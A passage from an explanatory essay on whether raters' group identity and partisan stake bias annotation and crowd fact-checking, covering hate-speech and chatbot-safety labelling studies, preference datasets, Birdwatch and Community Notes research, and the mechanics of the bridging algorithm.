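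The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and 0.99 times the African American pool's, and the second difference wasn't statistically significant. The gaps were wider for threats, with ratios of 0.82 and 0.71, but African American raters were slightly less likely than the control pool to label comments as insults. All the raters had passed a screening test that explained the right answers, which may have brought their standards closer together.

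Pools with similar overall averages can still disagree about particular comments. On about 12% of comments, the LGBTQ or African American pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences ran in both directions, as we would expect if group members know more. Raters who were simply defending their group would mostly have given stricter ratings.

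But chance differences also go in both directions, and five ratings per pool is a small sample. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the averages of two random sets of five from the same population will differ by at least a point about 5% of the time. Of the comments with gaps that large, 71% mentioned identity, compared with about half of those where the pools' averages matched exactly. That suggests identity matters, though comments about identity may also be harder to rate, which would make chance gaps more common.

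*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) looked more directly for group loyalty by comparing how raters inside and outside a group judged hate aimed at it. Group members had a mild tendency to rate the hate higher, but this didn't hold for every group. Older people and Mormons were among the groups with considerable gaps between insiders and outsiders. The paper calls the higher ratings overestimation, but it measures them against the outsiders' ratings, which could be the ones that are wrong.

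A rater who applies different standards to comments about different groups isn't necessarily defending one of them, either. *Rating the Raters* (2026) found that AI models used as raters also have different thresholds for hate depending on which group a comment targets, with Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 among the most sensitive. These models don't belong to any of the groups, though they may have learned the pattern from human writing.

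*Activating the Annotator* (2026) deliberately tries to bring raters' experience into the judgment. Some raters disclose their identity and complete other identity-related steps before labelling ambiguous posts, while a control group skips those steps and discloses its identity afterwards. The researchers chose posts without slurs or explicit attacks that someone with experience of the targeted group would plausibly interpret differently, rather than just find more upsetting. The design can measure how bringing identity to mind affects the labels, but a change could mean that raters remembered something relevant or that they became protective. Raters also explain each label in at least 50 words. Showing those explanations to outsiders, without saying who wrote them, and asking for a new rating would help distinguish between these possibilities.

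### Chatbot safety

The studies above mostly concern people's posts, whereas the DICES dataset concerns a chatbot's replies. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited American raters from different ethnic and age groups. The raters all judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. After the researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, each conversation had 104 ratings, compared with the three to five that most annotation projects collect.

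*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed these ratings with others from the United States and India, covering 252 raters and 1,340 conversations in all. In its opening example, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence makes Black raters more sensitive to the reference. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap that wide in one or two conversations in a hundred, so a few of the 350 would show one even if race made no difference.

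Across all the conversations, race alone had no clear effect, but some combinations of race and gender did. The analysis estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem. No obvious group interest explains the difference between these two groups of women. The estimates also rest on few people, as the sample had only 24 Asian raters who weren't South Asian.

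Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations in DICES, and their labels could serve as a test of raters' knowledge. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, mostly by labelling as unsafe what the majority had labelled safe. If one group of raters agreed with the experts more often than other groups did, it might have better knowledge. But these experts also write the guidelines that raters follow, so closer agreement could just mean that the group shares the company's idea of safety.

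### Preferences across countries and generations

Preference data poses a different problem, because raters choose the answer they like and there may be no correct answer for one group to know better than another. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collected scores from 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 AI models and rated the replies. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, while a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Participants chose what to talk about, so some of these shifts may reflect different questions rather than different tastes. Differences persisted, though, when people asked the same question. One cluster of identical prompts asked whether God exists, and the people who wrote them were evenly split between religious and irreligious.

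Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everyone. In the American sample, replacing a representative group with an all-white one left the population as a whole at least as well off, but left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others picked at random.

For each prompt, PRISM collected judgments from one person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, in which at least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts. In total, the dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

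In a separate survey of 15,000 people in those countries, Zhang and colleagues found that people within every country varied widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values, and in how much weight they gave to security or self-expression. A rater's nationality is therefore a poor guide to which answers that person prefers.

They also found that ratings can miss a group's preference because none of the replies shown to raters express it. Their example is a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, while others want a secular one. If all the replies are secular, a religious rater can only choose the one they dislike least. When models produced sets of four answers in the usual way, 15% of sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised this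 to 60%.

More recent work suggests that age matters more than ethnicity or politics, at least for general conversation. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of these differences are due to chance, because many lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance doesn't easily explain why the differences were about twice as large for age.

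No age group gains anything when a Google model beats a Mistral one, so the difference between age groups looks like one of taste. The researchers do have a stake, since they work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. Their data also offers little on safety, where group differences might matter most. Participants called it a tie 65% of the time when asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall.

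In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 Americans and Germans rate AI answers to prompts related to gender, a subject on which group differences were more likely. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, not in points on the five-point scale. Raters from the same group still often disagreed about toxicity. Agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

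### Evidence that demographics explain little

Other data shows hardly any difference between groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 raters on which of two actions was preferable in a given situation. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions that expressed particular traits at similar rates. This is good evidence against a general leaning toward or away from those traits in any group, though groups with the same average can still disagree about individual situations.

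Individual differences may also matter more than demographic ones. In an analysis by Homan and colleagues, a model based only on the identity of the rater and the conversation explained about 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the stage of data collection raised this to 60%. Demographics therefore add little once a developer has a record of how someone rates. This doesn't make groups irrelevant, because a person's rating habits already include whatever their group contributes.

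In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) cite Hu and Collier's earlier finding that personal characteristics account for less than 10% of the variation in annotations. Their own study tested whether AI models agree with some groups of human raters more than others. They had three models label texts from four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness, then checked whether each label matched those of individual human raters. The probability of a match was between 46% and 55% for every group, and the group the models agreed with more changed from one dataset to another. How much people disagreed about a text was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model matched a given rater.

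This suggests the models didn't consistently favor one group, but it doesn't show that the human groups agreed with each other. Suppose two groups disagree about 20 of 100 comments, and a model matches both groups on the other 80 and each group on ten of the 20. It will then match each group on 90 comments. Measured ambiguity also depends on group differences, because a text on which two groups reliably disagree will count as ambiguous. Brown and colleagues repeated the analysis without their measure of disagreement and got much the same result, so this problem doesn't undermine their conclusion about the models.

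Later studies differ on whether models agree with some groups of raters more than others. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) ran 21 tests on three datasets to see whether a model's labels disagreed more often with raters from some groups. No difference was significant after correction for the number of tests. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) used narrower groups that combined age, gender and region. It profiled models on three of its datasets and found them consistently furthest from men aged 18 to 30 in Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 in Oceania. Brown and colleagues had divided raters into white and non-white, which could hide such a gap.

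### What a majority vote hides

Even if group membership explains little on average, it can determine how raters judge a few items, and a majority vote can hide this. Suppose 12% of raters belong to a minority, and they and the other raters judge two chatbot answers. One contains a coded insult, which 90% of the minority and 20% of everyone else call unsafe. The other contains a crude joke, which 28% of each group call unsafe. About 28% of all raters object to each answer (0.12 × 90 + 0.88 × 20 = 28.4 for the insult), so a majority vote labels both safe.

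With five randomly chosen raters, each answer has about a 14% chance of being judged unsafe. With a thousand, the chance is practically zero, so hiring more raters doesn't help here either.

Reporting the results by group would distinguish the two answers, since the insult's rate is 90% among minority raters and 20% among the rest, while the joke's is 28% in both groups. This requires enough minority raters, but a random panel of five would include none about half the time.

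A developer could also decide in advance how many jury places each group gets, as Gordon and colleagues proposed in *Jury Learning* (2022). Ali and colleagues cite it for the finding that modelling raters individually helps recover minority views that a majority vote loses. The table shows how often a jury of nine would call each answer unsafe by majority vote.

| Jury of nine | Coded insult | Crude joke |
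|---|---|---|
| 1 minority member, 8 others | 5% | 8% |
| 3 minority members, 6 others | 28% | 8% |
| 5 minority members, 4 others | 80% | 8% |

Changing the jury affects only the answer on which the groups differ. The jury's makeup makes the developer's choice of how many places to give each group visible, but it doesn't determine the right number, which depends on why the groups differ. If the minority recognises an insult that others miss, there is a strong case for giving it more places. If the groups understand the answer equally well but have different values, the choice depends on whose values should count, perhaps those of the people the answer affects. If the minority is protecting its standing against fair criticism, extra places would build that bias into the verdict.

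Real groups are rarely as consistent as the minority in this example. In the DICES conversation about the lynching tree, 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, so a majority vote would have marked it unsafe. That result depended on who was in the pool, because an all-White pool voting as the White raters did would have passed the reply.

The way a developer combines ratings also affects the trained model. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority verdict. But keeping every rating also gave the model about three times as many labels to learn from, so including minority judgments may not explain the whole difference.

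### Group membership is not a measure of stake

Almost all of these studies measured which group a rater belongs to, and none randomly varied what that group stood to gain or lose. Aroyo and colleagues describe demographics as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Demographics are an even rougher proxy for a rater's stake in the outcome. Two Black raters may differ in how much a chatbot's reply about lynching affects them, and a white rater with Black children may care more than either.

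The comparison of hate aimed at a rater's own group and the studies of partisans rating posts from the other side come closer, because they take account of the target. Ali and colleagues gave participants a reason to influence the result by telling them that their ratings would help train future models. But every participant got the same message, so its effect is unknown.

To test directly whether a stake changes ratings, researchers could tell a random half of raters that their labels will set the moderation rules for their own community, and tell the other half that the labels are only for practice. Both halves would judge the same statements, some about their own group and some about another. If raters were stricter only about statements targeting their own group, and only when the labels counted, the difference would be an effect of the stake, though either bias or greater care could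 produce it.

Existing preference data can't replace that experiment. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that RLHF datasets don't reliably identify which rater made each choice. Without that information, nobody can check whether a rater holds their own group to a different standard than other groups.

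## How do platform users judge posts from their own side?

Researchers have tested something close to this with political partisans, who have a stake in which posts and news sites a social network promotes. The results depend a lot on whether people are assigned items to rate or choose them. Someone assigned 20 random articles has to judge articles from both sides. Volunteers can spend all their time on one post that embarrasses their party, and the strongest partisans are probably the most likely to volunteer.

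### Balanced crowds with assigned articles

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a politically balanced crowd, in which Democrats and Republicans count equally, could stand in for professional fact-checkers. The study used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Each of 1,128 Americans rated the accuracy of 20 random articles from only the headline and opening lines, and half also saw each article's publisher. Three fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

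The fact-checkers often disagreed. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, and all three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. When 22 crowd raters judged each article and could see its publisher, their average rating had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. Allen and colleagues conclude that a small crowd can match professional fact-checkers.

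Their main comparison makes the crowd look better than it was, though, because an average of three ratings is less erratic than a single rating and so easier to agree with. If fact-checkers correlate at 0.62 with each other, a fourth one of the same quality would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. By that standard the crowd did slightly worse than one fact-checker, which is still good for people who hadn't opened the article. The crowd also did best where the fact-checkers agreed. Given one true article and one that wasn't, 26 raters scored the true one higher at least 90% of the time when the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 74% and 78% of the time when they weren't.

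Many individuals misjudged headlines, and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did. But a crowd of Democrats alone wasn't significantly closer to the fact-checkers than the balanced crowd. Balance helps because partisan errors can cancel. If each side overrates its own articles and underrates the other side's by the same amount, the errors average to zero in an evenly split crowd. In a crowd that is 60% Democratic, a fifth of the error remains, however many people take part. The earlier pool, in which a fifth of raters always picked answer B, had no raters with the opposite bias to offset them.

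Allen and colleagues did not pay participants for matching the fact-checkers, because critics who call fact-checkers liberal could then have called the crowd liberal too. They also point out that the United States has two political camps of similar size. Where one group is much larger than another, a simple average of ratings could let the majority certify falsehoods that harm a minority.

### Telling raters that their answers will count

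Raters in that study had little to gain from being dishonest. In *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) gave some raters a possible reason to cheat. They told only half of 984 Americans that the overall results would go to Facebook, with the goal of showing more people the sites that earned high trust ratings. Everyone rated their trust in 30 news sites on a five-point scale. Ten sites were mainstream, ten were "hyper-partisan" sites with misleading coverage of real events, and ten mostly published false stories.

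Participants trusted the mainstream sites 0.74 points more than the others on average. Among those who had heard about Facebook, the gap was 0.02 points smaller, a difference well within chance. The published standard error makes a drop of more than about 0.13 points unlikely. The two groups' ratings had correlations of 0.87 and 0.88 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The message that Facebook would use their answers seemed to push Democrats and Republicans slightly further apart on how much to trust the same site (p = 0.035). The parties moved by roughly equal amounts in opposite directions, so the shifts cancelled out in the average. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because Epstein and colleagues hadn't planned this test in advance and treated the 89 sites as separate observations, although the same people rated many of them.

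Some of the crowd's success had more to do with distrust of unfamiliar sites than with honesty. Participants recognised only 30% of the sites and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest. Accounting for familiarity removed more than half of the 0.74-point gap. A partisan who has never heard of a site has little reason to promote it, but distrusting unfamiliar sites would also penalise reputable ones that are little known.

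Participants in a one-off survey also have little stake in the outcome. Each person in this one was among hundreds, answering once, for researchers rather than for Facebook. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that people might take their influence more seriously if the platform ran the survey. They also note that most Americans don't care much about politics, so the average result mainly describes people with little motive to cheat.

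A few committed partisans could go unnoticed in that average. Suppose one participant in twenty, on hearing about Facebook, had reversed their ratings and trusted the unreliable sites 0.74 points more than the mainstream ones. The average gap would have fallen by about 0.07 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Those few do little harm in a random sample, but where people choose what to rate, they might cast a large share of the votes on the posts they care about most.

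### When users choose what to judge

In January 2021, Twitter began a pilot of Birdwatch, now called Community Notes. Participants flag tweets they consider misleading, write notes explaining why, and rate each other's notes. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) studied the early users in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* and found that the partisanship of the people involved predicted judgments better than the content of the tweets and notes did.

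MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) reports that Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, while Republicans were 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. The table shows how often raters from each party called a note helpful.

| Raters | Notes by Democrats | Notes by Republicans |
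|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |

Raters from each party preferred their own party's notes, whereas both should have preferred the same party's notes if that party simply wrote better ones. Some of this preference may come from selection, because raters chose which notes to rate and may have sought out the other side's worst. Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Explore Partisanship in Twitter Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Program Birdwatch*, adds that the pattern appears to hold even for tweets that aren't about politics.

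Yet the flags were mostly defensible. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 of the tweets that users had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the flag on 86% of them. That is a small sample, and requiring only one fact-checker to agree is a lenient standard.

### How a biased motive can produce correct flags

Martel, Allen and colleagues argue in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation* that users' wish to be accurate and their wish to help their party can operate separately, and that users often need both motives to flag a post.

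Suppose that flagging a tweet and writing a note takes a user 3 units of effort, and that they value catching a falsehood at 2 and correcting the other party at 2. This user will flag only tweets that are both false and from the other side, because only then does the combined value of 4 exceed the effort. Their choice of targets is biased, but every flag is correct. A user who also values catching a falsehood at 2 but doesn't care about party will flag nothing. If the value the first user places on correcting the other party rises from 2 to 4, they will flag whatever the other side posts, true or false.

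Martel and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 2,380 Americans, who scrolled through 80 headlines and could flag any they thought false or misleading. Almost a third flagged nothing. The researchers ranked participants by political motivation, which combined dislike of the other party, strength of views and political knowledge. The more motivated half wrote 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines, while the less motivated half wrote 5,305, 61.5% of them on false headlines. The more motivated half was more accurate even though it was also more biased in what it flagged. Political knowledge might explain the extra accuracy, but dislike of the other party also predicted it when analysed separately.

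They then turned to Birdwatch's first six months, when 74% of the 4,025 users wrote no notes. For 461 flagged tweets, they had fact-checkers judge the content and other people judge which party each tweet favoured. Where they could infer a user's party, the flags fell as follows:

| Flagged tweet | Fact-checkers found it misleading | Fact-checkers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the other side | 67.1% | 16.2% |
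| Favoured the user's own side | 11.8% | 4.8% |

About 81% of the flags against the other side were correct by the fact-checkers' standard, compared with 71% of the flags against the user's own side. Users with more extreme politics wrote about twice as many flags on these tweets as moderate users, and both groups were right about 79% of the time. A later version of the paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, reports that politically motivated users' ratings of other people's notes are also high quality.

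These findings are correlations, and they come from a small pilot whose users Twitter admitted partly for political balance. Martel and colleagues acknowledge that the most extreme partisans might not care whether a tweet is true. Users whose flags are accurate can also miss many misleading tweets. If nearly all the users were Democrats, they could be right about almost every Republican tweet they flagged but fail to flag most misleading tweets from their own side.

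### Notes that disappear

On X (formerly Twitter), a Community Note appears under a post once a bridging algorithm finds enough approval among people who usually disagree. Contributors can keep rating the note, and it may disappear again. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that had appeared publicly and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes on politics or health, and notes on posts by accounts with many followers, were more likely to disappear.

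To find out why, the researchers grouped raters by how often they had agreed with the note's author in the past, then compared ratings from the four hours before a note appeared with those from the four hours after. The number of ratings rose by 39% after the note appeared. The balance of votes moved in the note's favour among like-minded raters and among the majority who were neither close to the author nor opposed, but against it among the author's usual opponents. The shift among opponents was more than seven times as large for notes that eventually disappeared as for notes that stayed. Opponents cast only 8% of the ratings in those eight hours, but a note that needs approval from both sides can't easily stay up without their support.

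Chuai and colleagues also reran the algorithm without the opponents' ratings. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. They conclude that polarised or strategic voting explains the disappearances better than poor notes do.

Some notes may have disappeared for a more innocent reason: many of the people who would object to them first saw them when they appeared in public. In that case, the early approval was never a real consensus, and the later votes corrected a mistake. Rerunning the algorithm without the people most likely to vote no can't rule this out, because excluding them would raise almost any note's score. Fact-checking the notes that disappeared would help, but Chuai and colleagues relied on the websites that notes cited. Opponents moved most clearly against notes that cited high-quality sites, which suggests partisanship, but the researchers accept that their data can't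 separate individual bias, ordinary political disagreement and organised manipulation.

A case from the 2024 UK election looks more like organised manipulation. The news outlet Indicator identified five accounts that worked to keep notes off 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others connected to the Conservative Party. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election, and nobody has established who ran any of the five. They regularly posted their own notes to argue that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on the same tweets.

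Notes on those tweets disappeared at a higher rate than usual, and Indicator writes that the campaign "appears" to be the reason. But Chuai and colleagues found that notes on political posts by prominent accounts disappear more often anyway. The five may also have picked tweets whose notes were already in dispute, and some of their objections were correct. Simulations suggest that a small minority of raters could hide chosen notes, but they don't show that these five did. X publishes the algorithm and the ratings, so researchers could run a stronger test by rescoring the notes without the five accounts' votes and counting how many would have stayed up.

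### Why Republicans' posts attract more notes

Republicans' posts receive more notes than Democrats' posts, though one might expect similar numbers if each side mostly checks the other. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 notes that users proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. About 60% were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that the algorithm accepted as helpful, the share was 70%, or 2.3 Republican posts for every Democratic one.

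That count doesn't by itself prove bias against Republicans. The number of accepted notes on posts by a party's supporters depends on how much they post, what share of their posts is misleading, and how likely a misleading post is to receive an accepted note. Even fair raters would produce unequal totals if one party's supporters posted more misleading content.

In a random sample of 474,394 posts, Renault and colleagues found more from Democrats than from Republicans, so volume can't explain why Republicans' posts receive more notes. They also considered whether Community Notes might have too many Democratic contributors. In that case, Democrats would propose extra notes on Republicans' posts, but many of those notes should fail for lack of Republican support, so the gap should be smaller among accepted notes than among proposed ones. It was larger, because the algorithm accepted 10.4% of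 the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts.

The early Birdwatch figures support their reading, because Republicans were harder on Democrats' notes than Democrats were on Republicans' notes. If those habits lasted and most notes still came from the other side, notes on Republican posts faced harsher opposing raters and still passed more often. Chuai and colleagues did find that notes on posts by left-leaning authors were more likely to disappear, which could add to the imbalance, but the difference is probably too small to explain much of it.

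Renault and colleagues go further and conclude that raters' political bias can't explain the asymmetry. That conclusion depends on the algorithm removing partisanship, and they didn't separately measure what share of each party's posts was misleading. A politically balanced group of assigned raters could estimate those shares by judging a random sample of posts from both parties, without seeing who wrote them or knowing which had received notes.

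### Does searching for evidence reduce partisan bias?

A politically balanced group cancels out partisan errors after people have made them. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce those errors by changing the task. They randomly divided American crowd workers into three groups. One group opened each article and rated how misleading it was. A second group also had to search for evidence before rating and link to the best they found. The third reviewed links from those searches, including the most popular ones among liberals and among conservatives.

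In each group, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each of 368 articles. About half the articles came from Allen and colleagues' set, and the rest came from a study in which crowds had judged newly published stories and done worse than a journalist. Four journalists also rated the articles, after doing their own searches.

| | No research | Own search | Other people's links |
|---|---|---|---|
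| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' average ratings, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Political articles from Allen and colleagues' set | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Articles from the other study | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Raters needed to predict a journalist's verdict as well as one other journalist could | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Raters needed to do so as well as three other journalists could | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

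Evidence brought liberals and conservatives closer together, most clearly on the political articles in Allen and colleagues' set. It made hardly any difference on the other study's articles, so the benefit depends on the material.

The two sides agreed most when they read other people's links, but large groups came closer to the journalists' verdicts when people searched for themselves. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who read the same links make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. Two opposing groups can therefore agree more without gaining as much in accuracy.

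The searchers' advantage may come partly from who stayed in the study. Searching took more work, and only 28% of the people assigned to it passed the qualifying stage, compared with 41% of those who did no research. Those who remained may have been more careful to begin with. This can't easily explain why reading other people's links narrowed the partisan gap, because 39% of that group qualified, close to the 41% without research.

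It's also unclear whether the evidence reduced bias or filled gaps in people's knowledge, since either would bring the two sides closer. The journalists' judgments can't settle this, because liberals agreed with them more than conservatives did. Liberals might have judged better, or the journalists might have shared liberals' leanings. The same doubt applies whenever researchers use fact-checkers to measure partisan bias.

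The raters were paid workers with no particular reason to favor one verdict. A strategic rater could paste in a link and still vote the same way.

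## Can a bridging algorithm cancel out raters' partisanship?

Partisan errors cancel out in a balanced crowd, but Community Notes lets contributors choose what they rate, so nine of a note's ten raters may lean the same way. In the early pilot, Twitter recommended a note once 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large enough group could get a note through by voting together. The bridging algorithm that replaced this rule is meant to estimate how a note would have done if both sides had counted equally, without asking raters about their politics.

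### How the algorithm scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the method. A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The algorithm then predicts the rating that each user u would give each note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is a single number for the whole platform, and captures how readily people call notes helpful in general.
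- i_u is the rater's leniency. Someone who calls almost everything helpful has a high i_u.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's. If they have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if they have opposite signs, it lowers it.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for leniency and viewpoint. This is the score that mainly decides whether the public sees the note.

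The algorithm has only the ratings to work from. It looks for the values that minimise

sum of (actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

across all raters and notes. This is called regularised least squares. The first part penalises wrong predictions, and the rest keeps the values small, so that a handful of ratings can't easily produce an extreme score. Raters who usually agree end up with similar values of f_u, while those who usually disagree end up with opposite signs.

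The penalty on the intercepts (μ, i_u and i_n) is five times the penalty on the viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they cared more about keeping bad notes off the site than about publishing every good one. Suppose ten raters, all with f_u = 1 and i_u = 0, call a note helpful, and μ is 0.17. Then i_n and f_n have to account for the remaining 0.83. We can't tell from these ratings whether the note is good or merely suits that side, so the penalties determine the split. Ignoring a little further shrinkage, the total penalty is smallest when f_n is 0.69 and i_n is only 0.14. With equal penalties, each would be about 0.41.

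That would be just enough to get the note published. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes X's basic rule, which is to publish a note only if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5. The heavier penalty on i_n stops a note from being published with only one side's approval.

A note also needs at least five ratings, and the algorithm ignores people who have rated fewer than ten notes. It labels notes with a very low i_n "not helpful", and those in between need more ratings.

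### Why a popular note can fail

In this example, μ = 0.17 and all ten raters have i_u = 0. Nine have a viewpoint of +1 and one has a viewpoint of −1. The table compares a partisan note with a broadly useful one.

| | Partisan note | Broadly useful note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, i_n | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Viewpoint, f_n | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Predicted rating from each of the nine | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Predicted rating from the tenth | −0.23 | 0.57 |
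| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

The partisan note has the higher average, and under the old rule nine "helpful" votes out of ten would have been enough. The new rule rejects it on both counts. (Nobody can give a rating of −0.23, but the formula is a straight line and has no lower limit.)

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains the calculation as drawing a line through a note's ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis. The slope of the line is f_n. When raters are equally lenient, as they are here, i_n is the line's height at the neutral midpoint minus μ. That height is halfway between the two sides' average ratings, at 0.37 for the partisan note and 0.67 for the other. Without the penalties, the lone opponent's rating would therefore count as much toward the score as the other nine combined.

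Jay Baxter, who helped to design the algorithm, thinks it benefits from partisanship. He argues that people who are inclined to reject a note will check its sources thoroughly before approving it, so the notes they approve tend to be accurate and neutral in tone. Contributors do seem to mark down one-sided notes. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 41,128 notes and found that those linking to highly biased sources got worse ratings, whichever side the source favoured. But people inclined to reject a note can also vote no without checking anything, and the formula gives that vote the same weight as a careful one.

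### Judging raters by whether they agree with the result

The algorithm also tries to remove unreliable raters. In the 2022 version, it fitted the model once, gave each note a provisional label, and counted how often each rater had matched those labels. It dropped raters who matched less than 66% of the time and people whose own notes had done badly, then fitted the model again. To stop people from copying a known result, it counted only the first five ratings on a note, and only those made within 48 hours. Together these filters removed about half of the raters.

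The 66% test may catch careless raters, but it measures agreement with a result the raters themselves produced. Like a bonus for matching an expert, it favours people who can guess the expected answer.

In September 2022, X gave contributors a more direct reason to conform by introducing a Rating Impact score. The score rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. A rater who wants to write notes therefore has a stake in matching the final status.

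Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, looked for signs that this changed people's votes. Raters on the smaller side moved towards the centre, from an average distance of 0.52 to 0.41. Among 1,202 users who were active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret these changes as strategic conformity.

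The same numbers could also result from people becoming more open-minded. The contributor pool was changing too, and each rater's viewpoint is estimated relative to everyone else's, so newcomers can shift a rater's estimated viewpoint even if that rater votes as before. Alimohammadi and colleagues partly address this by showing that established users shifted more than recent joiners, which suggests that the policy had some effect.

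One proposal is to give more weight to raters whose votes are predictable once the model accounts for their leniency and viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. This would remove the reward for conforming to the majority. However, someone who always votes with their party is also predictable, so the method wouldn't necessarily reduce a committed partisan's influence.

### Interests that both sides share

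The model can separate a note's helpfulness from a disagreement between two sides, but not from an interest that both sides share. Suppose the broadly useful note in the table corrects a post claiming that a popular tax break costs the government nothing, and raters on both sides receive the tax break. If their interest in it lowers every rating by 0.2, the nine raters give 0.57 and the tenth gives 0.37. The gap between the sides is the same as before, so f_n stays at 0.1. The model attributes the whole drop to the note's helpfulness, so i_n falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and X doesn't publish the note.

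These numbers illustrate what a single viewpoint dimension cannot capture, but they don't estimate how often this happens. A stronger shared interest could also push i_n low enough for the note to be labelled "not helpful", and the filter would then count that label against the raters who had judged the note fairly despite the interest.

A second viewpoint dimension might help if only some people on each side had the interest. Wojcik and colleagues used one dimension because the pilot had little data, and adding another barely improved the predictions. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) had much more data, and found in *Two Fault Lines* that a second dimension reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third made almost no difference. They interpret the first dimension as left against right, and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news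 outlets. If a left-wing and a right-wing rater both distrust those institutions, a model with one dimension would miss what they have in common.

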